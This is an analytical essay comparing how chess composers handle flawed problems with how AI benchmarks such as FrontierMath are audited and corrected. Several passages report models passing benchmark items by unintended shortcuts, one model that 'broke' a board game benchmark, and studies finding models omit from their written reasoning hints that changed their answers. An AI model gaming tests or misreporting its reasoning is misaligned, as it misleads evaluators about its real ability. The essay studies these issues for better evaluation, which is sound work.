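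The three years run from the publication of the fault, not of the problem. Suppose a composer publishes a two-mover in 2010, a reader publishes a cook in 2020, and a rival publishes a sound problem with the same idea in 2021. If a correction appears by 2023, the original keeps its 2010 date, and a tourney judge may count that against the rival's problem. Otherwise, the rival's problem counts as the earlier one.

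The original composer keeps the right to correct the problem even after losing the date. Anyone else may correct it too, preferably with the composer's agreement, and the composer still has to be named. For composer A and corrector B, the codex gives three forms of credit, in order of how much the correction adds:

- "A, correction", where B's name does not appear
- "A, correction B"
- "B after A"

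The two may sign it as a joint problem only if A agrees. The choice between the three forms is a matter of personal judgement, so a corrector and a composer can easily disagree. A reprint that differs from the first publication should also carry a label such as "correction" or "version". Mortimer's proof game, for example, is labelled "in a version by Frolkin".

These rules give credit for repairing a problem but not for finding the cook, although a magazine or a later author may name the reader who reported it.

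### Cooks found during a solving round

Under the codex's specimen rules, a championship solver who gives a cook instead of the solution earns the full five points but no bonus.

The solver must write out a cook as completely as a solution to that type of problem, so a cook in a three-mover needs every full-length variation. The director must decide before the tournament how to split the points between variations, but can only do this for the solutions known by then. The specimen rules don't explain how to split the points for an incomplete cook.

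The deadlines are much shorter than those for awards. Solvers receive the official solutions immediately after the round, and the director must announce any fault as soon as possible. Written protests are due within an hour of an announcement. A solver who disagrees with the director's decision has twelve hours to appeal to a jury made up of the director and two neutral people.

When a problem has a cook, solvers who found the composer's key keep their points because their solution is still correct. The championship can therefore correct the marking without replacing the problem or asking anyone to solve it again. A benchmark item can't always be repaired this way, as FrontierMath's corrections show.

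### Early corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark. Their checks covered correctness and ambiguity, and also whether shortcuts or pattern matching could replace real understanding. Epoch AI's figures for the faults that got past them have grown a great deal:

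| Date | Epoch AI's figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | About 1 problem in 20 | A second review of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 2% known, 10% assumed | Errors collected as they turned up |
| May 2026 | About a third, with fatal errors | An AI-assisted review |
| June 2026 | 42% | The corrections in version 2 |

At launch, Epoch AI compared the 1-in-20 error rate to those of other major machine-learning benchmarks and said it was expanding its reviews and its error bounty (a reward for reporting faults).

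The estimate affected what Epoch AI concluded about models. In October 2025, Epoch AI judged that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, another 10% might be faulty, and the remaining 20% was probably out of reach. But with faults in 42% of the problems, faulty ones could make up the entire 30% that Epoch AI hadn't counted as within reach. That is the extreme case, since some faulty problems can still be solved, but the 20% figure was much less certain than it looked.

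Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The first fixed an error in the grader. Epoch AI could re-mark the models' saved answers, and it found that five models had solved the problem. The second fixed an error in the problem statement. The saved answers were to the faulty version, so Epoch AI had to give models the corrected problem.

It did this only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved the corrected problem, and both were also among the five models that benefited from the new marking. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2.1 percentage points, and the two corrections together could raise a model's score by up to 4.2 points. A weaker model that was not given the corrected problem could have missed at most 2.1 points.

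Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of one of the ten public problems from Tiers 1 to 3. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as written. Several models are very unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by guessing, so when their shared answer differs from the answer key, the key or the wording is worth rechecking. A chess director would likewise recheck a problem if several strong solvers submitted the same unexpected key move.

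### Version 2

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
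|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original 350. This is more than the third that the AI-assisted review had flagged, so either people found further faults or version 2 also fixed some that weren't fatal. The proportion was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%), but Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the lower tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to fix.

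The changelog gives these totals without sorting the errors by type, but other evidence suggests what they may have been. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the errors it knew about as faults in the answer key or in the script that checks answers. A secondary source, systems-analysis.ru, says that version 2 changed both problem statements and the reference procedures for marking. It also describes an earlier second review of 35 problems, in which two had wrong answers, six lacked a necessary assumption, and two were too easy to guess.

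Only the two guessable problems gave models an unintended route to the answer. A wrong answer key mainly causes correct answers to be marked wrong, and a missing assumption can make a problem ambiguous or impossible. If the sample was typical, most of FrontierMath's faults were closer to "no solution" than to a cook. But 35 problems is a small sample, and the later audit may have checked for different things.

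It is also unclear whether Epoch AI would count an unintended route as an error. A review that checks only the mathematics would pass the problems that models solved by numerical shortcuts or with the 2011 preprint. A chess composer would have to correct a problem that has an unintended solution, but Epoch AI could reasonably leave a benchmark problem unchanged if the unintended route still uses the tested ability.

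The changelog doesn't show how the scores or the ranking changed either. The removals alone could have had a visible effect. Tier 4 went from 48 private problems to 41, so a model with ten passes would rise from 20.8% to 24.4% if none of those ten were removed, while a model that had passed several of the removed problems could fall. The corrections could matter more, since they affected far more problems. Epoch AI keeps the old version online under a separate label, so anyone can compare the scores of a model tested on both versions. A November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's Tier 4 page still lists version 2 as the latest change.

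### Automated audits

In several reviews, including Epoch AI's in May, AI models did the initial checking. Tu, Wang and colleagues, who described how benchmark authors become fixated on their own solutions, built BenchGuard, a program that looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, its reference solution and its grader. One benchmark's authors confirmed 12 of the issues BenchGuard reported. In another benchmark, it found 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified. An audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15.

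The authors' confirmation resembles the claims and replies of the chess tournament, since the people responsible for the tasks had to look at the evidence and admit the fault. The 83.3% figure means that BenchGuard missed one known issue in six, but it doesn't measure how many sound tasks BenchGuard would flag, and somebody has to check every flag. At these prices, that person's time probably costs more than the audit.

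*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar program, Auto Benchmark Audit, in which an AI agent checks one task at a time for hidden dependencies on the software environment, gaps in the instructions and weak grading. Many of these faults come from assumptions that the task's expert author never wrote down, and according to the paper, human reviewers can't reliably catch them.

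TestJack, from October 2026, re-examines solutions that have passed, which complements audits that start with failures, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. A solution that uses a shortcut is recorded as a pass, so passing solutions are the place to start looking for unintended routes. BenchJack can find such a route before any model has used it, but it can't show which existing scores are affected.

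An audit can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined audits that change a benchmark's items slightly and check how the scores change. They described five classes of failure in which the audit's conclusion is produced by implementation details that readers can't see in the published numbers, and demonstrated each one in an audit of their own. A cook doesn't have this weakness as evidence, because anyone can play through the moves on a board, regardless of who found it or what program they used.

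Programming contests have something closer to a cook. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes the "Hack" feature on the contest site Codeforces, which lets members submit test inputs intended to break other people's programs. If a program that passed the official tests fails on such an input, anyone can run it and see the failure. The input can then be added to the tests, so the input that proves the fault also repairs it. This works for a program with a definite correct output, but not for a shortcut that ends in the right answer.

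### How the two procedures differ

| | Chess tourney | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Anyone | Anyone, for the 12 public problems; for the rest, only people with access |
| Evidence | The moves of the cook, or the earlier problem | Usually private, like the problem itself |
| Deadline | Normally three months to challenge an award; three years for a correction that saves the priority date | None; Epoch AI corrects errors periodically |
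| Credit for finding a fault | None in a composing tourney; five points for a cook in a solving round | An error bounty |
| Label after a repair | "Correction" or "version" on the problem | A new version number for the whole benchmark |
| Effect on results | Other problems in the award may change places | Epoch AI marks stored answers again or runs models again |

The lack of a deadline suits a benchmark better than it would suit a tourney. A tourney prize rewards finished work, and its winner deserves an answer within a reasonable time. People keep using benchmark scores to compare models, so a correction is still useful a year later. The lack of a deadline also means that no FrontierMath score is ever final, so anyone quoting one needs to give the benchmark version.

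Benchmark labels are also less informative than chess labels. In chess, "A, correction B" appears on the problem that B corrected, and a reader who finds the original can see exactly what B changed. The label "v2" applies to all 338 problems, including the 203 that Epoch AI left unchanged, so someone who analysed a model's results on the old version can't tell from the label which results still hold.

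The bounty improves on the chess rules, which pay nothing to a person who finds a cook in someone else's prizewinning problem. People find faults in chess problems without a bounty because thousands of old problems are in print and they enjoy looking. Almost nobody can look for faults in FrontierMath problems as a hobby.

Epoch AI has also started to audit benchmarks more widely through a series called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. The series is meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Readers can filter its listings by whether a benchmark is verified, flawed, or lacking enough information for a verdict. A verified listing could become similar to the C+ that chess magazines print beside a tested problem, although C+ refers to one problem and a review covers a whole benchmark. The same newsletter reports that GPT-6 Astra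 found a "creative way to break" a board game benchmark of Epoch AI's own.

### Secrecy and outside checking

In chess, anyone can object to an award because the problems are published, and publishing them does no harm because people are meant to see them. Benchmark developers have good reason to keep items private, because a model trained on a problem and its answer may reproduce the answer without solving the problem. Twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so outside readers cannot check the others for mistakes.

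Outside readers can find mistakes in benchmark problems only when the problems are public. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader reported that a formula in one of the public sample problems made no sense. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, and a correction followed.

Another obstacle is that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An independent mathematician would therefore need the consent of a company whose models the benchmark ranks to check the answer key. To limit OpenAI's advantage, Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but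 not the solutions. This helps make comparisons between developers fair, but it doesn't let more people check whether the problems are sound.

Secrecy alone does not seem to explain the rise in the estimated error rate from 1 in 20 to 42%. The items of SWE-bench Verified are public, and estimates of its error rate also rose once OpenAI had engineers examine some of them closely. Publication allows outsiders to check an item, but somebody still has to do the work, which could take a specialist days for a hard FrontierMath problem. Publication also damaged SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of the repairs in training, which secrecy is supposed to prevent.

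Epoch AI could publish how many of the 147 faults were wrong answers, how many were missing assumptions and how many were shortcuts, together with each model's old and new scores. This would let readers judge whether the old scores were too high or too low, without revealing any problems that could help a model cheat.

Solving championships also need secrecy, because a solver who already knows a problem doesn't have to solve it. Under the specimen rules, the problems should be new or little known, and solvers get the solutions as soon as the round ends. The director needs to keep the problems secret only until then, and protests can start straight away.

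First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, works in nearly the same way. Between 2 and 5 October 2026, five AI systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions. On 14 October the organisers published everything, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs. Anyone who thinks a referee missed a gap or misjudged an unusual argument can now identify the exact line in the published material.

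The experts graded attribution of earlier work as well as correctness, and judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A grader who checks citations may notice when a solution relies on an old preprint, but a grader who receives only a number cannot.

The drawback is that each set of problems can be used only once. First Proof needs new problems for the batch it plans for January 2027, so scores from different batches also reflect differences in difficulty. Writing ten new problems every few months is manageable, but replacing all 338 FrontierMath problems that often would not be. Maintainers could retire and publish a small share of a large benchmark's problems each year, so that outsiders could check a sample while the rest stayed private.

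Open problems avoid much of the conflict because they have no known solution to hide. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from an existing Google project that writes conjectures in the proof language Lean, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says these statements may contain errors, since its staff are not Lean experts. Lean can check that a proof is valid for the statement it was given, but it can't check whether that statement is what Erdős asked. If a condition is missing or mistranslated, a model could pass by proving something much easier than the original conjecture.

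## Which parts of the chess standard carry over

Composers and benchmark authors both set a task with a particular route to the answer in mind, and both can miss another one. That similarity suggests holding benchmark items to the composer's rule of one route and no others. As an argument, it needs five premises:

1. The author can find out which routes to an accepted answer exist.
2. The response shows which route the solver took.
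3. A second route is a fact about the item, whoever attempts it.
4. A second route defeats the purpose of the item.
5. One second route is enough to spoil the work.

All five hold fairly well for a mate problem. Each is at least partly false for benchmarks, but some of the composer's habits make sense even when the five don't hold.

### Routes the author did not expect

A model's shortcut isn't different from a cook just because the item's author didn't anticipate it. Composers don't anticipate cooks either, since a composer who saw one coming would change the position to stop it. Under the codex, composers are still responsible for soundness. The usual objection to the comparison, that an item isn't at fault for a shortcut its author could not have anticipated, is therefore weak.

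### Open-ended routes

A program can try every line of a mate in two, but nobody can list everything a model might do with a question in ordinary language. So a benchmark author who looks for a second route and finds none has not proved that there isn't one.

This difference is real, but composers can't search most studies to the end either, and they still publish them. The WFCC's championship rules call only for computer testing "as far as possible".

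Benchmark authors can also make a bad route less likely to succeed by testing the same rule several times. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with ConceptARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as recolouring every object inside a box, and apply it to new grids. The original benchmark has three test grids per puzzle. The paper introduces 1,600 new puzzles with ten each, so a rule that depends on some accident of the examples has ten chances to fail.

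The best model got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Both shortcuts and occasional mistakes in applying the right rule contribute to this gap. A model that knows the rule and applies it correctly 95% of the time will get all ten grids right only about 60% of the time. Requiring all ten therefore excludes more unintended routes but also rejects more attempts that used the right rule, and strict tests of software repairs involve the same trade-off.

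### What the response shows

Chess solvers usually write out their route, but for a two-mover they give only the key, White's first move, so they can use what they know of composers' habits as a shortcut. In *The anatomy of chess solving*, Mukhuty (2025) explains that the key of a short problem is seldom a check and very rarely a capture, and suggests looking for White's most remote or idle piece. In a prize-winning two-mover by Alfred Olaf Karlstrøm from 1934, that piece is the queen, and Mukhuty correctly concludes that it must make the first move.

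The hint doesn't always reveal the key. In a two-mover by Lev Loshinsky from 1932, the idle piece is a bishop, but moving it at once fails because a black rook can capture on f7. The key is a knight move that prevents this capture and threatens the bishop move. A solver still has to find that move, but one who found most of the solution by knowing composers' habits scores the same as one who worked everything out from the position.

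A benchmark grader often has even less evidence of the route, because it may receive only a number. Evaluators can ask the model for its reasoning, but recent experiments suggest that this text is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint is added to a prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

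In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often models leave out such a hint by giving 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as an answer favoured by the user. Among cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the rate of acknowledging it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By a keyword count, models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but only 28.6% of the time in the answer itself, so an evaluator who keeps only the answer loses most of the evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

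Written reasoning seems to be a better guide on hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They compared these predictions with those of a second model that saw only the text so far. On MMLU, where most questions need recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the text and the internal activity became informative at more similar rates. The mismatch they measured fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work that similarly found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

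Even useful reasoning may contain steps that don't affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Those steps may still be useful, since a successful check doesn't change the answer either. But a careful-looking check at the end of a solution is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

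Judging a route by reading it, as in chess, works best for benchmarks where the route is something other than the model's own account of how it reached the answer. A Lean proof is valid or invalid regardless of what produced it. An agent's commands are also rather like chess moves, because software can record them as the agent issues them.

### Shortcuts that depend on the model

A cook exists from the day the composer sets up the position, even if nobody finds it for years. A benchmark shortcut, however, may exist for one model and not for another, depending on the model's training data, its tools and how the evaluator presents the item.

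In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from the original ConceptARC. They presented the puzzles as text, with a digit for each colour, and asked three models to state the rule as well as draw the output grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours. Somebody looking at the coloured picture would have no reason to think of it, since the colours have no numerical order. In this case, the error was detectable because the rule gave the wrong output on the test grid.

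A model may not take the same route each time it attempts an item. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases and classified its rules as intended, unintended or incorrect. The classification stayed the same in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare. An item can also acquire a shortcut after its release. Mondorf and colleagues point out that the original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on them.

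Chess verdicts depend on conditions too. The position with the pawn on a6 is sound as a mate in two but not as a study. Under the WFCC codex, the fifty-move rule doesn't apply to most compositions unless the composer says otherwise, and some winning studies would be draws if it did. A benchmark author can likewise specify the format, the tools and whether the model may search the web.

An evaluator may not know what a new model was trained on, and the training data changes with every release. Unlike a proof that a mate in two is sound, which stays true forever, a claim that a benchmark item is sound therefore needs a date and a description of the models its author tested.

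### Uniqueness and art

Composers want a single solution partly for artistic reasons. *How Relevant Are Chess Composition Conventions?* (Iqbal, 2013) observes that many composers and players nearly equate beauty with following conventions such as the ban on cooks and duals. Iqbal tested this with a computer program that composes three-movers and scores each one for beauty. No three-mover has ever scored above 5.

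| What the program required | Average beauty score |
|---|---|
| No cooks and no duals | 2.205 |
| A key that doesn't check, capture or restrict the black king | 2.272 |
| No cooks, no duals, and a key that doesn't check or capture | 2.152 |

On this measure, the problems that had to be free of cooks and duals were no more beautiful than the others. This is weak evidence against the composers, because the differences are tiny and the program mainly scores the visual appeal of a line of play, whereas a cook does harm by letting the solver miss the composer's idea. Human judges are not a reliable guide either. Iqbal compared three judges' scores for 145 published three-movers and found almost no correlation between any two of them.

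A benchmark doesn't need a unique solution, whatever uniqueness is worth as art, because any number of routes can use the tested ability. The author therefore doesn't have to eliminate every alternative route, but somebody has to decide which routes use the ability. A chess composer never has to make that decision about a second key, since any second key is a fault.

Another of Beger and colleagues' puzzles shows that the decision can be awkward. The solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the values that appeared least often and returned the second smallest of them, which gave the right colour. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect, only different from the intended ones. Claude's rule is an invalid shortcut if the puzzle tests whether a model grasps the idea of a centre, but a valid alternative if it tests whether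 a model can find some rule that fits the examples.

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because for roughly 19% of people's correct grids the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules for all of those grids, the human figure would be about 26%, though there is no reason to expect that. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no colour numbers to exploit.

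### One faulty item in a total

One cook is enough to make a chess problem unsound. But a benchmark score is a total across many items, so one faulty item in a hundred can change it by at most one percentage point and is no reason to discard the other 99.

Several faulty items can do more damage. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 items have an invalid shortcut, and that two models get these results:

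| | Sound items passed (of 80) | Items with a shortcut passed (of 20) | Score | Pass rate on sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 70 | 62.5% |
| Model B | 58 | 8 | 66 | 72.5% |

Model A has the higher score, but model B is better on the sound items. A came out ahead because it passed many more of the 20 faulty items than B did. If the shortcuts had let both models pass all 20, B would have led by 78 to 70. In the worst case, where one model passes every faulty item and the other passes none, nine faulty items are enough to reverse an eight-item lead on the sound ones.

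A might have been able to solve some of the 20 faulty items without a shortcut, so ignoring them could be unfair to it. But to stay ahead of B's 66, A would need to pass 17 of them that way, or 85%, and it passes only 62.5% of the sound items. The faulty items may also be harder than the rest when solved without a shortcut, since B passes just 40% of them. A very probably doesn't deserve first place.

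B's lead isn't secure either. If the 80 sound items are a random sample of possible items and the two models' results vary independently, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about seven points, so the gap could easily be luck. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Rankings do change when evaluators remove suspect passes, as happened in Ren and colleagues' comparison. The objection is therefore a reason not to reject a benchmark over one bad item, but it doesn't justify counting bad items in the total.

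### What survives

A benchmark author can still write down the intended route, as a composer does when entering a problem in a tourney with its solution and perhaps a note on the theme. Mondorf and colleagues do this unusually well by writing each puzzle as a program that specifies how to lay out the grid, which objects to select and what to do with them. As a check, they asked an independent person to match each puzzle to one of 16 concepts, and the person chose the intended one 96.75% of the time. Bean and colleagues suggest that a definition can also state what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

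Some abilities are harder to describe as a series of steps. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses this problem in language models that label texts for social scientists. Pita argues that agreement with human labels shows that a model is reliable but not that its labels are valid, because the model may be reacting to words that merely tend to accompany the concept. Pita proposes splitting the concept into questions and having the model support each answer with a passage from the text. For example, before labelling a text as expressing care, the model would have to establish that someone's welfare is at stake and that the writer takes a stance on their suffering. An evaluator can then see which part a model skipped, although Pita admits that "an audited path can still be the wrong one".

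Searching for other routes before release also carries over, though the search can't be complete. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all their puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or examples that didn't settle what the rule was. They corrected these before publication. Examples that fit two different rules are probably the closest thing to a cook in this kind of puzzle. Beger and colleagues' method would help find them: an author could ask several strong models for their rule as well as their answer, then read every rule that differs from the intended one. In Beger and colleagues' study, the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the stated rules are a reasonable place to look.

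When somebody reports a shortcut, the author should treat it as a flaw in the item and not only as misconduct by the model that used it. Solving championships do something similar when a problem has no solution. Every solver scores zero and receives the full time for the round, so the composer's mistake gives nobody a points advantage.

Marking down only the model that was caught would reward concealment. By Young's figures, if the models most and least open about using hints relied on them equally often, an evaluator reading their reasoning would catch the more open one more than twice as often. Repairing or removing the item for every model avoids this.

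### The case for any honest route

People who use AI to get work done can object to the idea of an intended route. An employer who needs a software fault repaired doesn't care whether the repair resembles the one a benchmark author had in mind. On this view, any honest route to a correct result should count, and a model that finds a forgotten preprint, or computes what the author expected it to derive, has shown useful resourcefulness. Beger and colleagues accept that it is sometimes desirable for AI to reason in ways that people don't, such as when it looks for new patterns in protein sequences.

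Chess gives this view some support. A cook counts against a problem in a composing tourney, but a solver who gives a correct cook in a solving championship earns full points. A benchmark score evaluates the solver rather than the problem, so the championship is the better model for it.

The argument is right wherever people want the result for its own sake, but it doesn't justify unintended routes that exist only in a test. One way to identify these routes is to ask whether they would work on a job that nobody has done yet. Searching the literature or running a computation often would work, but copying the developers' fix from a later version of the software or spotting which of four options looks right would not.

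What counts as honest also depends on the rules of the event, such as whether they allow the use of a computer.

Lucky rules, such as Claude's rule for the middle colour, are somewhere in between. An employer could find out how often such a rule works by giving the model more puzzles of the same kind, without asking how it reached its answers. Using ten test grids per puzzle therefore makes as much sense on this view as it does for finding shortcuts.

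The remaining disagreement is about what people use a score to predict. Suppose the shortcut in the 20 items of the two-model example is honest, and the model finds a published result and applies it. An employer whose work resembles all 100 items should then choose model A, which completes 70 of them. Someone who needs results that nobody has published should lean towards model B, which did better on the 80 items without the shortcut. A benchmark can serve both users by reporting both figures, but only if its author has recorded what each item was meant to test and which items had the shortcut.
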